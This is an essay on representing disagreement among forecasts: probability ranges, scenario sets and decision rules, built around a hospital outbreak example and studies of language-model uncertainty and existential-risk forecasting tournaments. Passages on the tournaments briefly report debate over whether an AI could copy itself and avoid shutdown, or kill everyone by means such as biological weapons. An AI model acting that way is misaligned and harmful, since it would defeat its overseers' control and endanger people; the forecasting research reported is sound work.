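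Dilation can still do harm, even if these replies make it understandable. Suppose two teams both give the hospital an 8% chance of an outbreak, and a survey of antibodies in the local population is about to report high or low levels, with equal probability. One team takes antibodies as a sign of protection and would move to 4% if levels are high and 12% if they are low. The other takes them as a sign that the infection is already spreading and would do the reverse. Before the survey, the teams agree on 8%, so the hospital keeps its money. Afterward, whatever the result, the range is 4% to 12%, which includes the 10% threshold, so free information has made a clear decision unclear. An assistant that reports ranges should expect this and explain it to users, who will probably assume that more research means a narrower range.

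Very wide ranges have the opposite problem, because evidence may not move them at all. If the range for a hypothesis starts at 0% to 100%, it stays there however strong the evidence, because it always includes probabilities so close to 0% or 100% that the evidence barely changes them. A range of 1% to 99%, however, moves to between 9% and 99.9% after evidence that is ten times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. In *How to be an imprecise impermissivist* (2022), Bradley argues that a large class of credal sets avoids the problem. That class doesn't include the range from 0% to 100%, and an assistant that gives this range to be safe can't learn from evidence.

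### Three sources of a model's range

A language model's makers can get a range of probabilities by asking the model for bounds, running it repeatedly, or comparing several models, since a model has no credal set that anyone can look up. The width of the range measures something different with each method.

A model asked for bounds reports the lowest and highest probabilities it rates as defensible. If the three analyses are in its context, it may simply report 3% and 25%. Otherwise, the bounds depend on what it learned in training about the subject and about how people use words like "plausible".

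With repeated runs, the range goes from the lowest answer to the highest, and its width measures the model's consistency. If the model reads the same three analyses and averages their probabilities in each run, five runs might give 11%, 12%, 12%, 12% and 13%. The range of 11% to 13% describes the model's consistency fairly but badly understates the uncertainty about the outbreak. An inconsistent model can instead overstate uncertainty, giving answers between 40% and 60% for the chance that a coin known to be fair lands heads. The width also depends on the number of runs and on how randomly the model picks its words. If the answers follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points, the gap between the lowest and highest averages 4.7 points in five runs and 10 points in a hundred. Reducing the randomness can shrink the gap almost to nothing. Averaging is the right way to treat this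 scatter because it is noise, but averaging the estimates of the hospital's teams would hide a disagreement that the hospital needs to know about.

When the prompt is reworded between runs, the spread of answers also reflects the model's sensitivity to phrasing. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, gave models everyday scenes and hypotheses about them, then added a sentence that made the hypothesis more or less likely. In 13 of 15 set-ups, which included GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, the new sentence moved the probability 2 to 9 points further when it followed "Here is something else you learned" than when it followed "Someone said that". That is a substantial difference, since the average movement was 16 to 29 points. Some discount for hearsay is sensible, but in many set-ups the "someone said" wording also made the models more likely to move in the wrong direction, which is hard to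 defend. Asking for five weighted estimates instead of one also changed the answers, reducing the share at the extreme ends of the scale in all 15 set-ups, by between 6.5 and 39 percentage points.

These were not forecasts, and nobody knows how far the probabilities should have moved. Still, a hospital that writes "we have heard that the strain is spreading" may get a different number from one that writes "the strain is spreading", and hospitals should know that. Asking the question in several wordings and reporting the range of answers reveals this sensitivity, but the range will be wide wherever rewording easily changes the model's answer, even when the evidence is clear.

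Disagreement among several models reflects differences in their training and design. It most closely resembles disagreement among experts, but models learn from much the same text, so their agreement can come from a shared mistake.

### Tests of whether width tracks ignorance

Yang, Muandet and colleagues (2026) tested all three sources in *Verbalizing LLM's Higher-order Uncertainty via Imprecise Probabilities*. To get bounds directly, they prompted the model for a lower probability that an answer is correct, "the smallest probability you consider plausible", and an upper probability, the largest it considered defensible. A program repeats the request until the lower probabilities of all the possible answers add up to no more than 100%. For a single answer, the width of the range measures the model's ignorance.

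Their first experiment used a puzzle in which they controlled chance and ignorance separately. GPT-5-mini saw examples of words changed by a hidden rule and had to apply the rule to a new word. The rule moved each letter 13 places along the alphabet and then brought the last letter to the front, so APPLE became RNCCY. The researchers also put some output letters in lower case at random. More examples help the model work out the rule but can't remove that randomness.

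With 80 examples, they raised the chance of a lower-case letter from 0% to 50%. The uncertainty in the model's ordinary confidence figures rose steadily, while the width of its ranges hardly changed. They then fixed the chance at 25% and increased the number of examples. The model made fewer errors and its ranges narrowed accordingly, but its ordinary confidence figures did not reflect the improvement. In this puzzle, the width of the ranges depended on how much the model had yet to learn and was largely unaffected by chance, as expected under the theory.

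They then turned to ordinary question answering and checked whether wide ranges pick out wrong answers. The measure is the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. Each test used 200 questions and five repetitions:

| Questions and model | One confidence figure | Top four answers with probabilities | Lower and upper bounds | Range over five runs |
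|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro, GPT-5 | 0.859 | 0.873 | 0.862 | 0.880 |
| MMLU-Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.733 | 0.765 | 0.786 | 0.747 |
| MAQA, GPT-5 | 0.758 | 0.767 | 0.771 | 0.775 |
| MAQA, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.689 | 0.703 | 0.730 | 0.698 |
| AmbigQA, GPT-5 | 0.776 | 0.767 | 0.771 | 0.793 |
| AmbigQA, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.669 | 0.670 | 0.713 | 0.598 |

MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice exam. MAQA and AmbigQA are sets of open-ended quiz questions, and these tests used only the unambiguous ones. Asking for bounds beat asking for one confidence figure in five of the six tests. On MMLU-Pro, the gain was 0.053 for Gemini but only 0.003 for GPT-5, much less than the variation between repetitions. GPT-5 did better on MMLU-Pro when asked for its top four answers with a single probability for each than when asked for bounds. The improvement is therefore real for Gemini but doubtful for GPT-5. Asking for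 bounds takes about as much computation as asking for a confidence figure.

None of these results test forecasts. The questions have answers that somebody already knows, so they test only the model's own ignorance, whereas nobody knows whether the hospital's new strain will arrive. An AUROC also depends only on the order of the scores, so it would stay the same if a model doubled the width of every range. These results therefore can't show whether a range of 3% to 25% should have been 6% to 15%.

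### Ranges from several models

For the several-model version, Yang and colleagues gave the letter puzzle to three OpenAI models and took the lowest and highest probability for each possible answer. The width of this range identified correct answers much better than the models' average probability did. Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026), in *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, explain that an average can hide disagreement, because five models that each prefer a different answer can have the same average as five that all hedge in the same way. The hospital's average would also be 12% if all three teams had said 12%.

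One system makes five variants of a small language model by training it further on the same material with different settings. The lowest and highest probabilities across the variants become the bounds for each answer. If one answer's lower bound is above every other answer's upper bound, the system gives that answer alone. Otherwise it lists all the answers that remain possible. On multiple-choice questions it gave a single answer 73–91% of the time, and 89–98% of those answers were correct. It also became less definite when its evidence was bad, which is useful. When researchers replaced the passage that a question relied on with an unrelated one, the share of single answers on a reading test fell from 31–48% to 4–8%.

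Manchingal and colleagues also checked the bounds, which few others have done. They grouped multiple-choice questions by confidence and tested whether the share of correct answers in each group fell within the group's range, which it did in 24 of 30 groups. Most of the misses were in the groups with the highest confidence, where the five variants' probabilities were slightly too close together. Adding variants can only widen the bounds, so five will tend to understate the spread. And because all five share the same underlying model, they can agree completely and still share its errors.

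A hospital that gets a wide range will want to know why it is wide. *XU-RS* (2026) describes a method for finding which words in a question account for the width for a given answer. On a forecasting question, such a method might identify the sentence about the new strain.

### Belief and Plausibility

In a proposal from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn suggests obtaining a range by asking experts two extra questions, how strong the evidence is that the event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. The answers divide an expert's confidence into three shares that add up to one. C is certainty that the event will happen, N is certainty that it won't, and I is ignorance. The lower end of the range, Belief, is C, and the upper end, Plausibility, is 1 − N. The matching single probability is C/(C + N), which leaves ignorance out.

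This shows how much a single number can leave out. An expert who gives a catastrophe 25% might have C = 25% and N = 75%, with no ignorance. Another who also gives 25% might have C = 0.1%, N = 0.3% and 99.6% ignorance. The second expert's Plausibility for catastrophe is 99.7%. Lohn points out that the AI sceptics at 0.1% and the concerned experts at 25% could have the same Belief in catastrophe, 0.05%, and disagree only about the evidence against it and how much is unknown.

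The approach has its own difficulties. If the hospital reads its range as a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 25%, then N is 75% and the matching single probability is 3/78, or 3.8%, which is far below the 12% average and on the other side of the threshold. Combining experts' judgments is even harder. In Lohn's example, two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If the rest of their confidence is ignorance, the combined range is 32% to 100%, which is entirely above both experts' figures. If the rest is certainty that no catastrophe will happen, one standard rule gives a single figure of 4.2% and another gives a range of 3% to 32%. Lohn acknowledges that such strange and varied results are an important shortcoming, and warns that Belief and Plausibility are not always bounds on a probability. The two extra questions still seem worth asking, even for someone who never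 combines the answers.

### Are the bounds as arbitrary as the number they replace?

If an assistant reports a range of 3% to 25% because the evidence doesn't determine a single figure of 12%, the evidence may not determine the ends of the range either. A consistent sceptic could demand a range for each end, and then a range for each end of those ranges. The pragmatic reply in the encyclopedia is that a model of belief should be only as complicated as its use requires, just as an astronomer calculating tides includes the moon and leaves out Venus. Weighting the members of the set does not help, because it turns the range back into one number. Equal weights on the hospital's three analyses, for example, give 12% again.

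The arbitrariness is easy to see in statistical methods. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) describes a common one, which keeps every model that explains the data at least a certain fraction as well as the best-fitting model does. Somebody has to choose the fraction. Suppose a team has records of 100 comparable hospital-years, eight of them with outbreaks:

| Cut-off, as a fraction of the best fit | Range for the chance of an outbreak |
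|---|---|
| 1 | 8% |
| 0.5 | 5.2% to 11.6% |
| 0.15 | 3.8% to 14.3% |
| 0.01 | 2.2% to 18.7% |
| Close to 0 | Close to 0% to 100% |

The cut-off of 0.15 can be justified by convention, since it corresponds roughly to a 95% confidence interval. Otherwise the choice is open. *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* (2026) reports that researchers have no agreed way to construct credal sets that is both principled and practical for large models. Feedback helps less with ranges than with single forecasts, because no numerical score for ranges can be strictly proper.

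But an arbitrary bound often does less harm than an arbitrary single number. At the hospital's 10% threshold, every cut-off below about 0.79 gives a range that includes values on both sides of the threshold. The choice between the mean and the median, by contrast, reversed the purchase decision. A user who wants to know whether the uncertainty affects the decision can therefore often get a stable answer even when nobody could justify the exact bounds. This depends on the threshold, though. If the stockpile cost $400,000, the threshold would be 4%, and the range would favour buying at a cut-off of 0.5 but would not settle the decision at 0.15.

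The cut-off works only within one kind of model, because it compares how well different probabilities fit the same data. It can't rank the team that counted past outbreaks against the team that assumed a new strain will escape immunity, since no outbreak of the new strain in the region has yet tested that assumption. The hospital's bounds depend on which analyses the assistant includes. A fourth team that estimated 60% would widen the range to 3% to 60%, even if its work were poor, and an assistant that searched longer would be more likely to find such a team. The objection holds for ranges of this sort, and the best an assistant can do is say whose estimates set the two ends and which ones it left out.

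## How expert disagreement is turned into scenarios

A scenario set shows whose estimates set the two ends of a range and ties each forecast to an assumption. An assistant can build one by finding the positions that informed people hold, tracing each to the assumption behind it, working out what evidence would change the holders' minds, and deciding whether to say how likely each scenario is.

### From three numbers to three scenarios

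A position is a way of explaining the risk, so the assistant should sort forecasts by their reasoning before it compares their numbers. If a second team counted past outbreaks and got 4%, it would belong with the team that got 3%. If another team got 8% by studying similar hospitals abroad, it would hold a different position from the surveillance team, even though their numbers match.

The assistant also has to check that everyone is forecasting the same thing. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reviewed forecasts of when AI will do most economically valuable work at least as well as people, one common meaning of "artificial general intelligence" (AGI). They found that differing definitions explain much of the apparent disagreement. In a 2023 survey they cite, AI researchers' median date was 2047 for machines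 that outperform humans at every task but 2116 for the full automation of labour. Similarly, if the hospital's historical team counted only outbreaks of more than 100 patients, some of the gap between 3% and 8% might disappear once both teams used the same definition.

To find out whether an assumption strongly affects a forecast, the assistant can ask what the other teams would forecast if they accepted it. If the surveillance team would move from 8% to 24% by assuming that the new strain will arrive and escape immunity, its dispute with the team at 25% is almost entirely about the strain. If it would move only to 10%, the two teams must also disagree about something else, such as how fast the infection spreads.

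The RAND review calls such points of dispute cruxes and identifies three that underlie forecasts of AGI: whether larger versions of current AI systems will be enough to reach it, how quickly the economy will adopt the technology, and how fast AI will improve once it reaches human level. The main positions combine different answers to these questions. People who think current methods will suffice and expect AI to speed up its own development tend to expect AGI by the early 2030s. Those who think the field needs a new approach may expect it in the 2050s or later.

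The review also describes what would resolve each crux. Both sides expect higher benchmark scores, so those wouldn't settle whether current methods are enough. The review suggests watching whether models that cost $10 billion or more to train can handle new kinds of problems.

More generally, evidence can be expected to bring two sides of a dispute together only if they predict different results. Suppose two forecasters put the chance of an outbreak at 8% and 25%, and a laboratory will test whether local antibodies stop the new strain. If both give a reassuring result a 50% chance, the lower forecaster might move to 4% after a reassuring result and 12% after a worrying one, and the higher forecaster to 10% or 40%. The gap of 17 points would become 6 or 28, which averages 17, so the test would not be expected to bring them closer. Now suppose the lower forecaster gives a reassuring result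 a 90% chance and would move to 6% or 26%, while the higher one gives it a 20% chance and would move to 9% or 29%. The gap would then shrink to 3 points with either result.

After these three steps, the hospital's scenario set might look like this:

| Scenario | Chance of an outbreak | Driving assumption | Evidence that would move its holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| The past repeats | 3% | Next year resembles the regional record | Outbreaks at several comparable hospitals this season |
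| Current spread continues | 8% | Surveillance data show what is circulating | Sewage tests that find far more infection than clinics report |
| The new strain takes hold | 25% | The strain arrives and existing immunity does little against it | Laboratory tests in which local antibodies stop the strain |

### Whether to attach weights

Climate scientists usually publish their emissions pathways without probabilities. The 2021 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, used five main pathways. Its best estimates of warming by the end of the century ranged from 1.4°C on the lowest pathway to 4.4°C on the highest. One reason for leaving out probabilities is that emissions depend on choices not yet made by governments, which are among the report's readers.

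The climatologist Stephen Schneider objected in 2001 that readers would then assign their own probabilities, knowing less than the scientists did. This partly happened when many studies treated the highest pathway as "business as usual", though the panel's 2021 report described the likelihood of such high emissions as low. The hospital could make a similar mistake by treating its three scenarios as equally likely. It also has less reason than a government to want scenarios without probabilities, because it can't control whether the strain arrives.

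The US Federal Reserve publishes a different kind of incomplete scenario set. Since 2012 it has published a chart that shows each policymaker's view of the appropriate interest rate as an anonymous dot. In September 2025, the dots for the end of that year ranged from 2.9% to 4.4%. The chart does not link the dots to forecasts of growth or inflation, so a reader can't tell whether the lowest dot came from someone who expected a weak economy or from someone who worried less about inflation. The RAND review argues that decision-makers need to know whether experts disagree about facts, models or values, so it ranks structured disagreement above consensus.

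The Federal Reserve's staff explain what would push the economy off course in each of their scenarios, but they don't say how likely each scenario is. They show probabilities for economic growth in a separate exhibit, without explaining what would cause each outcome. Adrian and colleagues point out that a policymaker can't learn from either how likely a financial recession is. Staff at the New York Fed have addressed this by using their judgement to give each scenario a weight, then combining the scenarios into one distribution.

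Adrian and colleagues propose to calculate the weights instead. Their method starts from a statistical forecast that covers all outcomes and looks for the weights that bring the combined scenarios closest to it. If that forecast gave the hospital's outbreak a 12% chance, equal weights on the three scenarios would match it, but so would 59% on the historical scenario and 41% on the new strain, so one probability can't determine the weights. A forecast of patient numbers would narrow down the weights if the scenarios also differed in how large an outbreak they predict. If the statistical forecast were 30%, no weights could match it, since no scenario goes above 25%, and the hospital would know that a scenario was missing.

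The method found a gap of this kind in the staff's work from December 2007, shortly before the financial crisis. The seven alternative scenarios included a credit crunch, but the set covered the risk of a deep recession poorly. The weights also changed sharply with the choice of statistical forecast, so the method's weights are only as reliable as the forecast used to calculate them. A hospital with a forecast it fully trusted could simply use that forecast.

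### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the largest attempt to find out why experts disagree about catastrophic risks. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics. According to a summary that Hadshar wrote with the institute, participants worked in teams over four stages to refine their forecasts and written reasons, and the institute gave prizes for good reasons.

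Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 in time to reward accuracy, so for distant questions the institute asked participants to predict what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and rewarded those who came closest. It calls this method reciprocal scoring.

The two groups remained far apart. The table combines figures from Hadshar's summary and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. A catastrophe means that more than 10% of humanity dies within five years. For the questions about AI, extinction includes the population falling below 5,000.

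| Event by 2100 | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

Few participants changed their minds, even though the institute paid for persuasion. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find this hard to explain if participants were weighing the evidence impartially, and easier to explain if they were looking for confirmation of their views and had little fear of being proved wrong about such distant events. Participants have offered more ordinary reasons, such as hastily written notes, replies that took a week, and teams of a dozen mostly anonymous members.

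Like the test of the hospital teams' assumptions, a later survey asked participants to estimate the risk on the assumption that AGI arrives by 2070. The superforecasters' median chance of extinction from AI by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' estimate had been about nine times the superforecasters' and was still six times as high, so disagreement about whether AGI will arrive by 2070 explains only a small part of the dispute. Participants also argued about whether an AI could kill everyone. Some said that remote populations would be hard to reach and that humans would have defences. Others replied that an AI might have many means, including biological weapons, and would need to succeed only once.

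Reciprocal scoring seemed to favour the sceptics, because the people who best predicted others' forecasts gave lower risk estimates. But superforecasters did better than experts only at predicting other superforecasters. They are a small community whose members often discuss forecasts with one another, so their advantage may come more from knowing each other's views than from insight.

### What 38 answers could settle

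The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had answers by mid-2025. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Educated members of the public did far worse, but individual experts and superforecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend.

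Experts and superforecasters tied overall, but their relative accuracy differed by subject. On four measures of AI progress, experts gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, while superforecasters gave them 9.7%. For example, experts gave AI an 8.6% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while superforecasters gave it 2.3%. Superforecasters came closer on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50.

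The four AI results are not independent, because faster AI progress raises all four. If they were independent, they would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. They are also about how capable AI will become, while much of the dispute over extinction is about what capable AI would do. Across all participants, short-run accuracy was almost uncorrelated with views on long-run risk, so the 38 answers did not show whose long-run forecasts deserve more trust.

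This is unsurprising, because the participants who worried most and least about AI had largely agreed on 45 shorter-run indicators. Questions that both sides answer similarly can't separate them, as with the laboratory test that both forecasters put at even odds.

For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics (nine of them superforecasters) to look for better questions. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap.

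One of the best questions they found was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer was expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of participants by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. The concerned group would learn most from progress in making AI pursue the goals its developers intend, while the sceptics would learn most from new lethal technologies or demonstrations of AI seeking power.

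Much of the disagreement was about timing. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause extinction or another severe harm, such as a collapse in well-being, within the next thousand years. But the sceptics' median estimate of when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, while the concerned group's was 2045. This gap came from different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group thought of the many large mammals that died out after humans arrived. Scenarios for this dispute should therefore reflect those starting points, because varying only how soon AGI arrives would miss most of what divides the two groups.

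### Who gets a scenario, and how much room

The tournament's results depend partly on who took part. About 42% of its experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, in which concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of its superforecasters. Half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, and those who stayed may have been unusually open to arguments about the end of the world. The experts' estimate of 3% therefore doesn't fairly represent what AI researchers think. But many AI researchers have never studied the question, so a representative sample of them might not be a better guide.

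An assistant has to choose which experts to include, but it can set the rule before it sees their forecasts. For the hospital, it might include every analysis that explains its method and uses data from the past two years. It should also count teams that share data and a model as one position, because otherwise a popular method would look like several independent confirmations.

A scenario set can also mislead through false balance, presenting views as equally well supported when they are not. In *Balance as Bias* (2004), Maxwell and Jules Boykoff studied coverage of global warming in four leading US newspapers from 1988 to 2002. About 53% of the articles gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans contribute to warming and the view that natural changes alone explain it, although scientists overwhelmingly held the first. The hospital's table could mislead in the same way, because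 it would give each scenario one row even if thirty epidemiologists accepted the surveillance model and only one expected the new strain to take hold.

Reporting how many experts hold each view helps, but it doesn't show how strong their evidence is. In December 2007, the New York Fed's staff put the chance that the US economy would shrink in 2008 at about 15%, while the average of a long-running survey of professional forecasters showed little risk of it. The staff were in daily contact with Wall Street and supervised the largest banks, so they could see financial stress that the survey's forecasters could not. Weighting the views by headcount would have played down the better-informed one. For each scenario, an assistant should therefore say how many experts support it and what they know that others don't.

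### Stories that seem likelier than they are

Adding detail to a scenario makes it easier to imagine but cannot make it more likely, because each added event also has to happen. In 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about the following year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would suspend relations. The second group gave the higher probability, even though its scenario required the same suspension plus an invasion.

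The new strain is the most dramatic of the hospital's three scenarios, and readers can easily forget that its 25% chance of an outbreak applies only if the strain arrives and escapes immunity. Suppose the strain has a 40% chance of arriving and, if it does, a 30% chance of escaping immunity. Then the chance of both is 12%, and the chance of both followed by an outbreak is only 3%. An assistant can prevent the confusion by giving the chance of the assumptions separately from the chance of an outbreak under them, and by describing all three scenarios in equal detail.

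### Panels simulated by a language model

An assistant that cannot consult real experts might simulate them. In *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, Ross and Ross (2026) had one language model play five experts on Germany's energy transition, in fields such as regulation, technology and public behaviour. The simulated panel chose 15 factors, gave each three possible states, and scored how strongly each state of one factor helps or hinders each state of another, from −3 to +3.

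A program then uses the scores to check the stories. For each factor, it adds up the support that each possible state gets from the states of the other factors. A scenario is consistent if no factor has another state with more support. In a hospital version, strict travel controls might score −2 for the strain's arrival and +2 for its absence. A scenario with both strict controls and the strain's arrival would then be inconsistent, unless other factors outweighed the controls. Fifteen factors with three states each give more than 14 million combinations, and a program can check far more of them than a committee could.

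Ross and Ross note that human panels have faults of their own. Organisers pick small groups, dominant members can sway the others, and minutes rarely record dissent. Anyone can rerun the simulated panel, and it keeps a full transcript, which came to more than 250,000 words. Its experts are also instructed to argue and not to agree too quickly.

But the simulated experts must still agree on one answer for every item, and the later steps use that answer. This discards the disagreement, which is what the hospital most needs to see. All five experts also come from the same model, so if all five favour the surveillance analysis, that is no more evidence than if one does. Using different models, as Ross and Ross mention, would help somewhat. A simulated panel can suggest scenarios and catch contradictions, but it can't show what real epidemiologists believe. An assistant that uses one should say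 so and look for a real person or published analysis behind each position.

Drafting scenarios from published disagreements is a safer use of a language model. Language models wrote most of the text of RAND's AGI review from researchers' outlines. When the researchers checked the text, they found some invented citations and some passages that overstated how confident the sources were. In a set of scenarios, that kind of overstatement can make a cautious expert appear to hold an extreme position.

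### The case for one broad distribution

A rival view is that lasting disagreement calls for a single forecast that accounts for all of it. If equally informed people have argued over a question for years without settling it, anyone who sides firmly with one camp assumes, with little reason, that the others are wrong. The camps may also disagree less than they seem to, because people with early and late best guesses for AGI often give substantial probability to each other's dates. On this view, everyone should hold one broad distribution over the possible dates and plan for its full range, not just its middle.

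The tournament supports this view on accuracy, since the median forecast beat the typical participant by about one standard deviation on the questions that have been resolved. Forecasts on long-run questions are harder to pool. 88 superforecasters and 29 AI experts answered the question about extinction from AI. Because more superforecasters took part, a median across everyone would lie close to their figure.

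A broad distribution also works better for quantities than for events. Its width shows the reader how much is unknown about a date or a number of patients, but for a yes-or-no event such as the hospital's outbreak, the distribution is a single probability, which doesn't show that the teams disagreed.

Even for dates, a distribution leaves out the experts' reasons. In the RAND review, some experts expect AGI in the 2040s because they think current methods need major changes. Others expect capable AI much sooner but think it will not transform the economy until the 2040s. A government that saw only a distribution centred on the 2040s would not know whether to watch laboratories or businesses' adoption of AI.

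People can also use the reasons to revise the forecast. Suppose the hospital had given its three scenarios equal weight and then learned that the new strain had died out abroad. It could drop the 25% scenario and average the other two to get 5.5%. If it had only the 12% average, it would have to ask for a new forecast. An assistant that prefers one broad distribution can avoid this problem by listing the scenarios and weights it used to build the forecast.

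## How to decide when the forecasts differ

The hospital can keep considering all three scenarios, but it still has to decide whether to buy the stockpile. Before choosing a decision rule, it should check whether the disagreement affects that decision.

### When the spread matters

The hospital's 10% threshold is the price of the stockpile, c, divided by the loss from an outbreak without it, L. The disagreement matters only if

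lowest forecast < c/L < highest forecast

This hospital's threshold falls between the forecasts, but other hospitals with the same forecasts and the same $1 million price may have an easier decision. If an outbreak would cost a hospital more than about $33 million, its threshold is below 3% and buying is worthwhile under every forecast. If an outbreak would cost less than $4 million, the threshold is above 25% and buying isn't worthwhile under any of them. An assistant that doesn't know how much its user could lose can give these two figures, and many users will then not need to follow the dispute.

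A similar test works for longer lists of options. The user can drop any option that another option beats under every forecast. In *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues contrast three rules for deciding with a set of probabilities. All three exclude such options and reduce to ordinary expected value when the set contains only one probability. The choice of rule matters only when the forecasts disagree about which option is best.

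### Six rules, applied to the hospital

Let V(a, p) be the expected value of action a, in millions of dollars, if the chance of an outbreak is p. Buying is worth −1 under every forecast. Not buying is worth −10p, which is −0.3, −0.8 or −2.5 depending on the forecast. In the table, "min" and "max" are the lowest and highest values across the three forecasts.

| Rule | Choose the action a with | Buying | Not buying | Result |
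|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | the highest average of V(a, p) | −1 | −1.2 | Buy |
| Maximin expected utility | the highest min V(a, p) | −1 | −2.5 | Buy |
| Maximax | the highest max V(a, p) | −1 | −0.3 | Do not buy |
| Weighted best and worst case | the highest γ × max V(a, p) + (1 − γ) × min V(a, p) | −1 | −2.5 + 2.2γ | Do not buy if γ is above about 68% |
| Minimax regret | the lowest max regret | 0.7 | 1.5 | Buy |
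| E-admissibility | the highest V(a, p) for at least one p | Best at 25% | Best at 3% and 8% | Either |

Equal weighting gives the 12% average. Sarma and colleagues report the complaint that this result depends on how many forecasts happen to be available. If another team repeated the historical count and also got 3%, the average would fall to 9.75% and the hospital would keep its money, even though the repeated count added no new information.

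Maximin expected utility ranks each action by its worst forecast. Troffaes (2007), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, compares it to a game against an opponent who picks the probability that hurts the player most. For the hospital, only the highest forecast, 25%, affects the decision. If the team behind it withdrew its analysis, the hospital would stop buying, and no change in the other two forecasts could have that effect. A hospital that uses maximin should therefore be strict about which analyses it includes. Maximax ranks each action by its best forecast. Few people adopt it, though some theorists consider it no less rational than maximin.

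The weighted rule lies between these extremes. The decision-maker chooses γ, the weight given to the best case, from 0 to 1. Not buying beats buying when −2.5 + 2.2γ is above −1, which requires γ above 1.5/2.2, or about 0.68. Sarma and colleagues used this rule to describe how cautiously their participants chose.

Regret is the difference between an action's expected value and that of the best action under the same forecast. If 3% is right, a hospital that bought is $0.7 million worse off on average than if it hadn't. If 25% is right, a hospital that didn't buy is $1.5 million worse off on average. The minimax regret rule is to choose the action whose largest regret is smallest, which here is buying. In a choice like this one, the result depends on which end of the range is further from the threshold. The top is 15 points above it and the bottom is only 7 points below.

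Isaac Levi's rule, E-admissibility, permits any action that is best under at least one forecast in the set. Buying is best at 25% and not buying is best at 3%, so the hospital may do either. Levi adds further conditions that depend on the decision-maker's values. For instance, the hospital might choose the permitted action with the better worst case, which is buying.

### The caution inside a single forecast

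The weighted rule also shows that a single forecast implicitly sets how much weight the best case gets. For this purchase, a hospital that gives the best case a weight of γ acts exactly as if the chance of an outbreak were 25% − 22% × γ. The mean forecast of 12% therefore corresponds to a weight of 59%, and the median forecast of 8% to a weight of 77%. An assistant that pools by the median instead of the mean affects the purchase as if it had raised the hospital's weight on the best case by 18 percentage points. The assistant probably didn't intend this, and the user can't see that it happened.

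Defenders of single forecasts can answer that a cautious user should give more weight to the possible loss. If a $10 million loss would force the hospital to close a ward, for example, the hospital could count it as $15 million. That lowers its threshold for buying to 6.7%, so it would buy even on the median forecast. This is a good answer for caution about large losses, and a user with a single forecast can apply it without help. But it treats a well-founded 8% and a disputed 8% alike, so a hospital that wants to be more careful when experts disagree also needs to be told about the disagreement.

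A spread also leaves the user to decide how much weight to give the unfavourable forecasts. Some users will want to make that decision themselves. Others will find it a burden, which an assistant can lighten by stating the weight at which its advice would change: "Buy, unless you would put more than about two-thirds of the weight on the most reassuring analysis."

### More than two options

With only two options, E-admissibility gives the same answer as a rule called maximality, which permits an option unless a single other option does better under every forecast. With three options, the two rules can give different answers. Suppose the hospital could buy a half-sized stockpile for $0.6 million that halves the loss from an outbreak. Its expected cost would be $0.75 million, $1 million or $1.85 million under the three forecasts. It is never the cheapest option, so E-admissibility rules it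 out. Maximality permits it, because it costs less than the full stockpile under the 3% forecast and less than no stockpile under the 25% forecast.

Yet the hospital could do better by tossing a coin between the full stockpile and none. The expected cost would be $0.65 million, $0.9 million or $1.75 million, depending on the forecast, which is $100,000 less in each case. Troffaes uses a case of this kind to argue for E-admissibility. A hospital board may reasonably find this unpersuasive, since the argument is based only on expected costs and few boards would gamble between full protection and none.

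Maximin can lead to a similar mistake. In Troffaes's example, the chance that a coin lands heads is somewhere between 28% and 70%, and a player chooses among six bets. Maximin selects a sure payment of 2.35. But a player who chose at random between two of the other bets, with probabilities of 20% and 80%, would receive 2.40 on average, whatever the chance of heads. E-admissibility permits three of the six bets, maximality permits four, and interval dominance, a still looser rule, permits five.

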